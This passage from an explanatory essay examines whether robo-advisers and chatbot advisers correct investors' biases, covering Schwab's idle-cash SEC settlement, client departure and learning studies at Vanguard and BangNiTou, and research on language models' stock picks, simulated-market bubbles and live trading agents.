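The simulation also used 500 separate companies, and in most years some of them fall even if the market rises. A typical automated manager holds perhaps ten funds, and a fund that covers a whole market falls below its purchase price much less often. The benefit for its clients is therefore probably smaller, and it is zero in a tax-free retirement account.

### Idle cash at Schwab

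The Vanguard service cut its clients' cash from 19% of their wealth to 2%. Schwab's software, by contrast, kept 6% to 29.4% of its automated portfolios' assets in cash between March 2015 and November 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022).

Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as free of advisory and hidden fees. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved the clients' cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid them. Schwab had found in its own analysis that holding this cash would earn clients less for the same risk under most market conditions, but it did not tell them.

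Three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. About $52 million was repaid profit and interest, and $135 million was a penalty. Schwab still holds cash in these portfolios. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, it directs clients to disclosures about how it earns income from the cash.

At Morningstar's average of 13% in cash, a $50,000 account would hold $6,500 in cash. If the rest of the portfolio earned 7% and the cash earned 2%, the cash would lower the client's return by 0.65 points, or $325 a year, more than twice the usual 0.25% fee.

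But cash also lowers her risk, so not all of the $325 is a cost. Her provider's bank pays less interest than she could get elsewhere, and only that difference works like a fee. If the bank paid one percentage point less than a fund of government bills, the difference would be $65 a year, or $147 at the highest cash level the regulator found.

The software in this case had none of the client's biases, but it still lost her money. A rule reflects the aims of whoever wrote it, and Schwab gained when this one held more cash.

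### What clients have earned after fees

A client's actual returns may differ from those a model predicts. Condor Capital, an American wealth manager, tracks real accounts and publishes the results in its *Robo Report*. It measures returns after fees and ranks each account against a benchmark adjusted for its mix of assets (*2024Q3 Robo Report*, 2024).

The adjustment matters because a raw comparison with a share index mostly measures how much of each account is in shares. Vanguard's *Understanding robo-advisor performance* (2023) puts the five-year returns of most automated managers at 2% to 5% a year. The S&P 500 returned roughly 10% a year over the five years to September 2023, so a client in a fund tracking it would have done far better. But that fund held only large American companies, which did very well in that period. Most automated portfolios also held foreign shares and bonds, and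 bond prices fell sharply in 2022.

The same thing happens over a longer period. A mix of 60% US stock funds and 40% taxable bond funds would have returned about 9.2% a year before any management fee, based on the returns Morningstar reported for the decade to 2025. An investor holding this mix would have trailed the stock funds by about four percentage points a year because she had chosen less risk, and no software could have changed that.

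Asset mix also explains most of the difference in returns among automated managers. InvestmentNews' *When it comes to investment returns, not all robos measure up* reports after-fee returns for 2016 ranging from 10.75% at Schwab to 5.55% at Vanguard, whose foreign shares did badly after Britain voted to leave the European Union. In the autumn of 2025, portfolios weighted towards large, fast-growing American companies were doing best, according to ThinkAdvisor's *10 top performing robo advisors q3 2025* (2025).

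Condor Capital's *The Robo Report (R) Edition 39 Covering the First Quarter of 2026* (2026) covers 34 accounts at 24 providers. Schwab came first over one year because 49% of its shares were foreign, and SoFi came first over three years because it held more large American growth companies than its benchmark. Condor Capital attributes Fidelity Go's lead over eight years to its tax-advantaged municipal bonds.

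Correcting clients' home bias would have reduced their returns over some recent periods and raised them over others. Neither result is much evidence about whether diversifying was sensible. Schwab also ranked first despite the cash it held, which suggests that over a single year the choice of markets can easily outweigh the costs.

A saver who could hold the same funds in the same proportions herself and rebalance once a year gains from an automated manager only if its better rebalancing, tax savings or prevention of mistakes is worth more than its fee. At 7% a year, $50,000 grows to $193,480 in 20 years. After the usual 0.25% fee, it grows at 6.75% to $184,640, which is $8,840 less. Tax-loss harvesting could cover that fee for a client with large short-term gains in a taxable account. For someone who saves only in a retirement account, the case for paying the fee depends mostly on what she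 would otherwise have done with the money.

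## Do the biases come back in the decisions clients still make?

A client's biases can return in any decision she still makes. She chooses whether to join, how much risk to declare, when to add or withdraw money, and how to run any accounts she keeps elsewhere. She can also leave after share prices fall, just when the automated manager would be buying.

### Who joins, and with how much

Around 2021 Vanguard, which sells both human and automated advice, surveyed more than 1,500 American investors who had either a human or an automated adviser. Of those with an automated adviser, 88% said they would be willing to switch to a human one. They didn't have to act on that answer, but people do seem to be uneasy about handing decisions to software. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named this unease in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), after finding that people avoid algorithms once they have seen them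 err.

The unease does not appear everywhere. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to judge answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically prefer the human answers. This result may not carry over to automated advisers, however, because judging an answer is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

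The gains also depend on which clients overcome the unease. Rossi and Utkus report in slides from 2020 that the Vanguard clients who gained most included inexperienced investors, frequent traders and people holding a lot of cash. Those who already owned mostly index funds gained least.

In China, the investors with the most to gain from an automated manager were less likely to join one. In *Beyond Performance*, Hao, Hu and colleagues studied BangNiTou, which Vanguard and the Chinese company Ant Group launched in April 2020 inside Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users. It accepts accounts as small as about $140. The clients in the study were 31 years old on average and had 67,665 yuan (about $10,000) in Alipay. Before joining, they had earned better risk-adjusted returns than Alipay's other fund investors, spread their money more widely and bought fewer of the previous year's winners,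 although they traded slightly more. Together, all these characteristics explained little about who joined.

Hao and colleagues contrast this with American evidence that poor performers and under-diversified investors were more likely to sign up. They suggest that where few people have had access to advice, better-informed investors are the first to see its value.

Even those who joined BangNiTou committed little to it, with the average client putting in 6.5% of her Alipay assets and the median client 2.4%. Distrust or caution about a new product could explain this. Reuter (2022), in *Discussion of Beyond Performance*, asks whether clients held back to avoid paying the fee of up to 0.5% a year on more of their money.

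### Changing the risk level and moving money

A client can still sell shares after a fall by changing her answers to the software's questionnaire. Suppose Ruth puts $50,000 into a plan with 90% shares and 10% bonds, bond prices don't change, and shares fall by 30%. Her account drops to $36,500. She then changes her answers to say she is a cautious investor, and the software moves her to 40% shares. When shares return to their old price, she has $42,757. If she had left her answers alone, the software would have rebalanced to 90% shares and she would have had $50,579. Changing her answers would have left her better off if shares had kept falling, but she couldn't have known whether they would.

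Providers differ in how much choice they leave clients. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in a paper also called *Algorithm Aversion*, studied about 55,000 clients of Vanguard's service between January 2014 and March 2018. The software had five investment paths, but 96% of clients were on two. Clients' ages predicted their returns almost as well as their mix of shares and bonds did, so their taste for risk probably had little influence. BangNiTou's clients can reject the recommended strategy and pick another, as long as its expected return is between 2.5% and 12% a year. The app warns them if their choice doesn't match the risk preferences they declared.

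BangNiTou's clients also moved money in and out often. In the eight months after joining, the average client deposited 2,116 yuan a month and withdrew 855, with an average balance of 4,584. Deposits are expected in new accounts, but withdrawals of that size suggest that many people treated the service as one more fund to trade. Hao and colleagues did not test whether clients timed these moves badly.

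### Who leaves after a bad month

Greig and colleagues measured how often clients left Vanguard's service after the American share market had fallen. Once clients joined, human advisers stayed in touch with them. According to Rossi's *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors* (2023), clients with more than $500,000 had their own adviser. Vanguard assigned clients to whichever adviser was free for the first call, so the kind of adviser a client got was close to random.

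Some advisers kept more of their clients than others. For each client, Greig and colleagues calculated the proportion of the adviser's other clients who had stayed, so that the client's own decision could not affect the adviser's score. They then split the advisers into halves.

| Clients who left in a month | After the market rose | After the market fell |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers who kept more clients | 0.28% | 0.30% |
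| Advisers who kept fewer clients | 0.37% | 0.51% |

For clients of the less successful advisers, a falling market raised the rate of leaving by 37%, or between one and two extra departures per 1,000 clients. If the market fell in four months of every year, about five extra clients in 1,000 would leave each year. Even if each lost 10% by sitting in cash during a recovery, the average loss across all clients would be only 0.05 percentage points a year.

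Clients can leave the service without selling their investments. A client who kept her index funds and stopped paying Vanguard's 0.30% fee could end up better off, provided she rebalanced and did not start trading.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from a calm period. American shares never fell by as much as 20% between January 2014 and March 2018, so the data provide little information about how clients would react to a crash like that of early 2020, when American shares lost a third of their value in about five weeks, or to the sharp fall of April 2025.

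### Dislike of algorithms or dislike of losses?

Greig and colleagues explain the departures with a model in which a client doesn't know how good the software is and learns from its results. She starts by expecting it to beat her own investing by m₀ points a year. After a year in which it beats her own investing by y points, or trails it if y is negative, her new estimate is

m₁ = w × m₀ + (1 − w) × y

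where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her original opinion. The surer she was at the start, the higher w is. Using the software also bothers her, by an amount equivalent to losing φ points of return a year. Apart from random influences, she leaves if m₁ falls below φ.

Suppose she expects a gain of 2 points, the bother is worth 0.5 points, and the software trails her own investing by 10 points in its first year. If she was fairly sure of her opinion, with w = 0.9, her new estimate is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points, and she stays. If w is only 0.5, her estimate falls to −4 points and she leaves.

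In this model, aversion to algorithms can mean a low opinion of the software, uncertainty about it, or continuing discomfort with using it. The more successful human advisers removed about 90% of the extra departures after falls. In the model, this is because they made clients less uncertain. They also reduced departures after good months by 23%. Long-standing clients did not react significantly to falls, presumably because they had learned what to expect. A good adviser still made them about 21% less likely to leave, so Greig and colleagues conclude that discomfort matters more than a low opinion of the software.

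Long-standing clients may also have stayed calm simply because the nervous ones had already left. And because software managed every portfolio in the study, there is no comparison group with human-managed portfolios. Clients of a human fund manager might leave just as readily after a loss, in which case clients would be reacting to the loss rather than to the algorithm.

### Selling a fund and blaming its manager

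Investors behave differently when someone else has made the decisions. Chang, Solomon and Westerfield (2016), in *Looking for Someone to Blame*, found that people who hold on to losing shares are quick to sell losing funds. Their data are records for 1991 to 1996 from the American discount broker whose customers Barber and Odean had studied. The table shows how likely investors were to sell a holding in a month when they sold something. Its figures come from the paper's 2013 draft.

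| | Holdings at a loss | Holdings at a gain | Disposition effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, all investors | 21.7% | 25.6% | 3.9 |
| Share funds, all investors | 32.5% | 25.9% | −6.6 |
| Shares, investors who also held funds at the time | 18.9% | 20.5% | 1.6 |
| Share funds, investors who also held shares at the time | 23.2% | 18.3% | −4.9 |

In the lower half of the table, the same investors favoured selling winners among their shares and losers among their funds in the same months, so the difference is not just between two kinds of people.

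Chang and colleagues explain this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that conflict. An investor believes she bought for good reasons, and then the price falls. If she picked the share herself, the easiest way to resolve the conflict is to tell herself the fall is temporary, so she keeps the share. If she bought a fund, she can blame the manager and fire him by selling the fund.

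They tested this on 520 students, who traded with imaginary money for 12 weeks. Some could trade shares in 30 large American companies and the others could trade 30 actively managed funds. Part of their course grade depended on their returns. When the website reminded students why they had bought something, those with shares showed a larger disposition effect and those with funds showed a larger reverse effect. Another version of the website, which replaced "buy" and "sell" with "hire" and "fire" and linked to the fund managers' biographies, also increased the reverse effect among students with funds.

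Selling a losing fund could be sensible, because poor results are evidence of a poor manager, but changing "sell" to "fire" does not make the results any worse. In a survey afterwards, the students who saw these versions did not report learning more than the others, although the biographies may still have told them something useful.

*Cut your losses and let your profits run* reports three experiments whose results only partly agree. The disposition effect reversed when people invested someone else's money, as the blame theory would suggest. But it also reversed when people attributed their gains to outside factors and their losses to their own faults, whereas the blame theory would predict that they would hold on to their losing investments.

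Automated managers mostly use index funds, whose managers make few decisions that anyone could blame them for. In the brokerage records, investors sold winning and losing index funds at nearly the same rate, with an insignificant disposition effect of 0.35 points. Clients of an automated manager therefore have little reason to blame a particular fund, but they can still blame the service that chose it.

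The departures from Vanguard after market falls fit this account, but they also fit the learning model. Both predict that newer clients will react more strongly. Newer clients know less about the software and are also more likely to have less money than they paid in. Under either explanation, leaving because the whole market fell is probably a mistake, since a general fall is weak evidence of how well the software works.

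### Do clients invest better in their other accounts?

Blame gives clients a reason to leave, but those who stay might learn something. Most researchers can't check this, because they see only the money the software manages. Hao and colleagues could, because 74,090 BangNiTou clients kept buying and selling funds themselves in Alipay. They compared these self-run accounts in the year before clients joined with the same accounts in the eight months after.

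| | Self-run accounts, before joining | Self-run accounts, after joining | Accounts run by BangNiTou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share funds, as a part of fund holdings | 71.4% | 80.5% | 62.4% |
| Index funds, as a part of fund holdings | 29.1% | 26.2% | 63.6% |
| Concentration index | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Purchases that went into the past year's best-performing fifth of funds | 49.0% | 66.1% | 5.2% |

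The concentration index is the sum of the squared portfolio weights. A portfolio of two equal holdings scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and one of five equal holdings scores 0.2. After joining, clients spread their own money over more funds, but they chased past winners much more than before and held fewer index funds.

Hao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clients became less biased, because they compare them with similar Alipay users who never joined. Both groups diversified, but the clients' concentration index fell by 0.05 more, a substantial effect. Both groups also chased winners while share prices were rising. The proportion of purchases going into past winners rose by 15.6 percentage points among those who never joined and by 0.8 points less than that among clients, so this bias grew in both groups, only very slightly less among clients. The study did not test the disposition effect.

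It is also unclear how clients would have learned. The app offers articles about diversification and biases, but the average client opened it 17 times a month for a total of 161 seconds. Copying the software's choices does not explain much either. Clients who read BangNiTou's quarterly reports put 1.11% of their first-quarter fund purchases into funds that the software held for them, compared with 0.92% for clients who did not read the reports. Reuter considers the difference economically small. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, automated advice improved how people repaid debts, but they learned nothing from it, although they saw the advice only once and the debts were hypothetical.

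### What the advertising test can show

Clients chose to join, so they may have been about to diversify anyway. Reuter notes that the risk-adjusted performance of their self-run accounts seems to have started improving before they signed up. To deal with this, Hao and colleagues used an advertising campaign from October to December 2020, in which Alipay showed randomly chosen users a pop-up advertisement for BangNiTou.

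Of the users who saw the advertisement, 8.07% joined, compared with 3.47% of the others. If the two groups are otherwise alike and the advertisement affects people's investing only by getting them to join, any later difference between the groups must come from the additional 4.6 people in every 100 who joined. Suppose the concentration index fell by 0.005 more on average in the group that saw the advertisement. Dividing 0.005 by 0.046 gives the average effect on the additional people who joined, a fall of about 0.11.

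By this method, joining improved five of the six habits the study measured. But the groups that Hao and colleagues compared were probably not alike. They kept only users who had traded both before and after the campaign, who made up 68% of those who saw the advertisement and 37% of those who did not. Users saw it only if they logged in, so the group that saw it was probably more active from the start. Reuter notes that keeping only these traders also weakened the test, because it shrank the gap in joining rates from 4.6 percentage points to 2.5.

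The size of the result is another reason for doubt. The method implies that joining lowered the concentration index by 0.41, over four times the difference found by directly comparing clients and non-clients in the same sample. An investor who started at the average of 0.51 would end up at 0.10, far better diversified than the software's own portfolios. One of the researchers also works for Ant Group, which co-owns the service.

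Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Digital Transmission of Financial Knowledge* that prompts sent to randomly chosen users of a Chinese platform led them to invest more in shares, diversify better and earn higher risk-adjusted returns. Users responded little at first and more after repeated exposure. That makes it more believable that some learning took place. But the platform combined an automated adviser with an online community of investors, according to slides by Yeung, one of the researchers, so the software may account for only part of the benefit.

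### The return on everything a household owns

The return on all its money matters most to a household. BangNiTou's clients held 70% of their fund money in share funds before joining and 80% afterwards, even counting the part that the software ran more cautiously. Rising share prices probably caused much of the increase. Still, a manager with 6.5% of a client's money has almost no control over the client's total risk, and clients who want more risk than the manager allows can take that risk elsewhere.

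The gain is limited in the same way. For the accounts that Reher and Sun analysed, a switch to an automated portfolio was worth about 2.7 percentage points a year at equal risk. That would be $1,350 a year if Ruth moved her whole $50,000, but only $88 if she moved 6.5%, or $3,250. She could easily lose that much by trading more in the account she kept. If selling one share and buying another costs 1%, replacing an extra fifth of the remaining $46,750 each year would cost her $94.

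Picking shares does much less harm when a client does it with a small account and the software manages the rest. If Ruth kept $2,500 to trade with and trailed the market by four percentage points a year, it would cost her $100 a year, or 0.2% of her savings. The small account might make it easier for her to leave the other $47,500 alone, but a lucky win might lead her to move more money into it.

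Records from one company rarely show which of these happens. The average client had 67,665 yuan in Alipay before joining and 113,087 afterwards, and Reuter asks whether people were moving money in from elsewhere. If so, part of the apparent change in their portfolios came from savings that had been missing from Alipay's records. A Vanguard client who moves her money to another broker after a bad month disappears from Vanguard's data. Researchers could have traced such a move by a Swedish investor in the country's wealth-tax records, but Sweden abolished the tax in 2007, before automated managers had become common.

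## Do chatbot advisers remove the biases or repeat them?

An automated manager asks every client the same questions, but with a chatbot the investor chooses what to ask. Ruth can ask how to invest $50,000, whether to buy more of the chipmaker, or whether the carmaker will ever get back to $40. Her habits can therefore shape the advice she gets, and she still has to act on it herself.

Surveys differ on how many investors use chatbots. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant surveyed 2,175 retail investors for *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (2024) and found that nearly half already used generative AI, mostly to gather and interpret information. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) cites recent surveys in which 54% to 70% of investors had used AI for information or to support a decision. Katanich (2025) reports eToro's finding that nearly one in five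 investors use such tools to make or adjust portfolio decisions. Much of the difference is probably because the surveys asked about different uses, and looking something up is a much smaller step than changing a portfolio.

AI may also change how much risk people take. Business Today's *AI makes 64% of affluent Indians more willing to take investment risks* (2026) describes an HSBC survey in which nearly two thirds of wealthy Indians said AI had made them readier to take calculated risks, the highest proportion in any major market. Taking more risk would help someone who keeps too much in cash, but it would hurt someone who already holds only four stocks and decides to try options.

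### Asking for shares or asking for a portfolio

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026, *AI Managed Household Portfolios*) collected share recommendations from several language models every day and tracked the shares' performance. The models recommended undiversified portfolios. They favoured large companies, shares that were expensive relative to accounting value, and shares that had recently risen. Above all, they picked companies getting a lot of media attention, much as Robinhood's customers bought shares that had caught their attention.

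These picks earned no statistically significant abnormal return compared with shares of similar size, valuation and recent performance, whether the researchers simulated holding them or trading them actively. A common flaw in back-tests of language models is that the models may have learned the later prices in training. That could not have happened here, because the researchers collected each recommendation before those prices existed.

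A portfolio with no abnormal return can still be a bad one. Suppose an index fund has an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 16%, and a handful of recommended shares has the same expected return but a volatility of 24%. The fund's Sharpe ratio is 0.31, so if it were leveraged to a volatility of 24%, its expected excess return would be 7.5%. An investor who holds the shares instead has a return loss of 2.5 points a year, or $250 on $10,000.

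Chatbots give better answers when researchers ask for a whole portfolio. Fieberg, Hornuf, Meiler and Streich gave 32 models 64 investor profiles and found that the recommended portfolios generally suited the investors, though with some home bias. But Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) found that chatbots' advice increased several portfolio risks, including concentration in one country and trend chasing. Instructions designed to correct the biases only partly worked.

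The wording of the request probably explains much of the gap between the stock picks and the portfolios. Someone who asks which shares to buy has already ruled out an index fund. The model has to pick a few companies out of thousands, and it is likely to name those that appear most often in its training text or in the news. Textbooks, advice columns and online forums have answered questions about how to invest a sum of money many times, usually by recommending a few broad funds.

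Real conversations fit this explanation. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) summarises Baldinger's study of an investing app whose users talked to an assistant built on ChatGPT and Gemini. When users did not mention a particular share, about 90% of the assistant's recommendations to buy were for funds. Users asked about buying a fund in only 3.5% of their prompts, but the assistant recommended one in 18% of its answers, so it often brought up funds when the user had not. Gupta, a finance professor, supervised Baldinger's doctorate, so his post is informed but not independent.

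Models also have biases of their own. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, found that models often stick to an initial judgement about an investment despite evidence against it, as people with confirmation bias do. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) reviews research in which models favoured large companies and contrarian strategies. The preference for large companies matches what Carlin and colleagues found, but the contrarian preference seems to contradict the models' tendency to favour shares that have risen. A model may support buying out-of-favour shares when asked a general question, but still name companies in the news when asked which shares to buy.

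Models do not always favour the country where their developers trained them. The same review cites work by Cao and colleagues in which American models gave more optimistic forecasts for Chinese companies, because the models had learned from different amounts and kinds of text about the two countries. An investor cannot easily guess which country a model will favour.

### How much of the client's situation matters

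A good adviser would take account of a client's age, income, savings and plans. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether four OpenAI models do. They invented 1,000 clients whose characteristics varied almost independently, so that a rich client was about as likely to be young as old. Each model built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 investment products, once with web search and once without.

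Ross and Lo then trained a simple statistical model to predict each portfolio from the client's characteristics, and measured each characteristic's share of the total contribution to the prediction. They squared these shares and added them up. The sum would be 1 if one characteristic accounted for the whole prediction, and 0.1 if ten contributed equally.

For the older GPT-4o's allocation to shares, the sum was 0.78, and the statistical model explained 88% of the variation. Across most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. These models gave shares to risk-tolerant clients and bonds to cautious ones, largely regardless of income. The newer GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly.

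Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse", the reduction of a complicated decision to one or two inputs. Their standard is the legal one, under which advice must suit a client's whole situation. Simple portfolio theory is more forgiving. For an investor with risk aversion γ, the rule behind the Belgian alter egos becomes

w = μ / (γσ²)

where w is the fraction to invest in shares. With an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 16%, someone with a risk aversion of 3 should hold 65% in shares and someone with 5 should hold 39%. Age and income do not appear in the formula. They matter once the theory includes future wages, or when a client will soon need the money. A 68-year-old who plans to buy a house next year should not get the same portfolio as a 30-year-old just because both call themselves bold.

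The greater problem is that stated risk tolerance is a poor measure. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, cite a correlation of only about 0.3 between people's stated risk aversion and their choices when money is at stake. What people say about risk can also change with the market. If Ruth told a chatbot after a 30% fall that she had become a cautious investor, a model that relied mainly on that statement would suggest selling shares after their price had already dropped.

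Web search had mixed effects. The table shows two measures for each model. Concentration is the sum of squared portfolio weights, as in the study of BangNiTou's clients. Similarity compares the portfolios of every pair of clients and is 1 if they are identical. For example, if one client has 60% in shares and 40% in bonds and another has the reverse, the smaller weights for each asset add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the score is 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67.

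| | Concentration, no search | Concentration, with search | Similarity, no search | Similarity, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Even without search, the portfolios were far more diversified than the average BangNiTou client's before joining. Search diversified them further, but it also made the GPT-5.4 models' advice to different clients more alike, perhaps because every search led to the same popular products. Ross and Lo count this as a loss of personalisation. But some similarity is a good sign, because most small savers need much the same portfolio, a broad fund mixed with a suitable amount of safe assets.

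The test does not show what advice an ordinary user would get, because Ross and Lo supplied a complete description of each client and a menu of products, and someone who types one sentence into a chatbot supplies neither.

### Language models in a simulated market

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tests whether models show trading biases themselves by having them trade with each other. The experiment adapts a market that Vernon Smith and colleagues designed for people in the 1980s. In most sessions, 20 copies of one model traded one stock for 20 rounds, after three practice rounds. Other sessions mixed 12 copies of one model with 12 of another. Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares.

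The share's true value is easy to work out. At the end of each round it pays either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal chances, an average of 0.7, while cash earns 5%. After the last round, the experimenters buy every share back for 14. Someone who holds a share worth 14 can therefore expect 0.7 a round, exactly what 14 in cash would earn, so the value is

0.7 / 0.05 = 14

in every round. The instructions gave the models this calculation. A trader who pays 20 for a share gives up 1.0 a round in interest to receive 0.7 on average, and loses another 6 at the end unless she can sell to someone else first.

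Each round, the traders wrote notes for themselves, forecast future prices and submitted orders. A program then chose the price at which the most shares would change hands. Many markets had bubbles, in which the price climbed well above 14 and later fell back. The table shows the typical gap between the price and 14, calculated here as the square root of the average squared gap that Ouyang and Sui report.

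| | Gap when all traders used the model | Gap in mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.7 | 10.0 |

Two versions of the same model family could behave very differently. Llama 3.1 produced one of the worst bubbles, while its successor priced the share almost perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose gap was 4.3. All 14 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about any particular model an investor would use today.

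The models also extrapolated, expecting recent price movements to continue, as trend chasers do. After a 10% rise in the latest round, their forecast return over the next ten rounds was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than otherwise. This was clearly a mistake, because every trader knew that the share was always worth 14.

### Do the models sell winners?

Ouyang and Sui tested whether a trader was more likely to be a net seller, offering to sell more shares than it offered to buy, when the price was above its average purchase price. They used this test instead of calculating PGR minus PLR, and they counted the initial shares as bought at 14. A paper gain raised the chance of net selling by 3.9 to 5.0 percentage points, or by 1.6 to 3.3 points after controlling for the trader's own price forecasts. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the models show a strong disposition effect.

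The test has a weakness, because in this market a gain often meant that the share was overpriced. A trader that still has its initial shares and ignores what it paid should sell at 18 and buy at 12, since the share is worth 14. It will then sell at a gain and buy at a loss, and the test will count it as biased. Allowing for forecasts removes part of this problem but probably not all of it, because the models' forecasts were poor. Comparing traders that faced the same price but had paid different amounts would be more convincing.

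Yee and Koh found almost no disposition effect in four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which were also in Ouyang and Sui's experiment. Yee and Koh used invented assets whose prices moved randomly, so a gain was not evidence that an asset was overpriced. The models also showed less loss aversion than people. A typical person accepts an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible win is about $225, while the models accepted it for possible wins of $112 to $190.

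The researchers had told the models behind these figures to act as analytical investors. Models told to find losses especially painful required $300. Models told to value the wisdom of the crowd followed the crowd 90% of the time.

The two studies suggest that language models have at most a small disposition effect when their instructions ask for rational decisions, and that other biases are easy to induce. A user who tells a chatbot how much she hates losing money may therefore get advice that reflects the same aversion to losses.

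Ouyang and Sui also tried to change the models' behaviour by writing two versions of the prompt for each of 20 patterns of thinking, one encouraging it and one discouraging it. The table gives what appear to be average share prices. The average was 17.0 without any such instruction.

| Pattern | Price when encouraged | Price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an overpriced share to resell it | 22.0 | 15.4 |
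| Following recent price trends | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.2 (not significant) | 14.7 |
| Disposition effect | 15.2 (not significant) | 16.5 (not significant) |
| Loss aversion | 14.1 | 16.8 (not significant) |

Discouraging trend following and extrapolation brought prices closer to 14. Encouraging loss aversion also did this, presumably because loss-averse traders would not pay high prices, so one bias offset another. The instructions about the disposition effect made no significant difference to prices, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that telling a model to avoid the effect would remove it.

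More capable models may be less biased. Ouyang and Sui cite Bini and colleagues, who found fewer biases in larger models, and Cartea and colleagues, who found that making models reason for longer reduced but did not end speculation in bubbles.

### Agents with live prices

Evidence on more recent models comes from agents that trade in real markets. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans who hand their share portfolios to AI agents or have AI write trading programs for them. The most detailed record so far is of cryptocurrency trading, in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026). They studied two systems their own company had built, in which users set an agent's risk appetite and other preferences and the agent then traded.

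The second system ran on live prices from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. Most of its agents used the Chinese model Qwen 3.7 Plus. The agents traded perpetuals, which are contracts that follow an asset's price, never expire and let traders borrow to increase their bets. Barton and colleagues compared them with retail traders on the same exchange over a few days in August.

| | AI agents | Retail traders |
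|---|---|---|
| Trades that made money | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit over a week | 15% | 53% |
| Bets on rising prices | 78% | 60% |
| Median time before closing a position | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

The agents did worse than retail traders who were trading far too often for a long-term investor. The comparison covers only 353 of the agents' trades, and the retail traders came from a leaderboard, which may leave out some of the least successful. But the agents as a group also lost money over a longer period, and a company has little reason to exaggerate the failures of its own product.

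Some of the agents' mistakes resemble human ones. The agents saw a list of the day's three biggest risers, three biggest fallers and three most traded coins. Nearly half of their purchases and bets were in coins on the list, about five times the share expected by chance. They chose the third biggest riser 1.75 times as often as a comparison with the coins ranked just below it would predict, although the unlisted fourth was otherwise similar. Attention-driven buying in people has been hard to separate from other reasons for buying, but here the cut-off isolates the effect of the list.

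The agents showed little sign of selling winners too early. Of all their positions, 43% were at some point up by at least 3% within a day, and almost half of those ended in a loss because the agents held on while the gain disappeared. Closing positions automatically at set prices would have added about 39 basis points per position. Selling winners sooner would therefore have helped the agents, whereas it hurt the investors Odean studied.

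The agents also did not adjust their bets to risk. The median agent borrowed enough to hold $5 of a coin for every $1 of its own, so a 20% fall in the coin's price would wipe out its stake. It borrowed this much for both the least volatile coins and the most volatile, whose prices moved nearly six times as much. The typical loss per position rose from 0.1% for the least volatile sixth to 1% for the most volatile.

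Stating the danger of forced closure did not help agents avoid it. When opening 45% of their positions, agents wrote down how far the price would have to move before the exchange closed the position by force. The exchange force-closed 5.8% of those positions, against 1.2% of the others. People in the Konstanz experiment likewise ignored reminders of their own selling plans, while automatic orders changed what they did. The user's settings mattered much more than what the agent wrote, since agents whose users chose a higher risk level borrowed more. An investor who is overconfident when she sets up an agent will therefore have one that takes too much risk.

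Better models may not solve this. Barton and colleagues gave several leading models 416 situations from the live system and found no statistically detectable difference in decision quality between them. But the decisions were bets over a few hours in a volatile market, where skill may hardly exist, so the result does not apply to long-term portfolios.

### What investors did after asking

The studies above cover only what models recommend or do themselves. Baldinger's data link users' conversations to their trades, so she could observe what users did after talking to a chatbot. The data include about 70,000 pairs of questions and answers from Mezzi, an American wealth management app that added its assistant in November 2024. Users had connected their brokerage, retirement and other accounts at different institutions, which avoids much of the problem of seeing only one account.

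Gupta used difference-in-differences, since users started talking to the assistant at different times. Index funds' share of new purchases, relative to individual shares, rose by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta reports this as an increase of about 23%, which implies a starting share of about 33%, so users still put most of their new money elsewhere. The change appeared in the month people started using the assistant and was still there nine months later. The idiosyncratic risk of what they bought fell by 11% to 14%, and the funds they bought were cheaper.

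Baldinger estimates that using the assistant cut investors' return loss, the expected return they give up through poor diversification, by 43 basis points a year on average and by 101 for those who had been least diversified. On $50,000, that is $215 or $505 a year. These are expected returns, so users have not necessarily earned the money.

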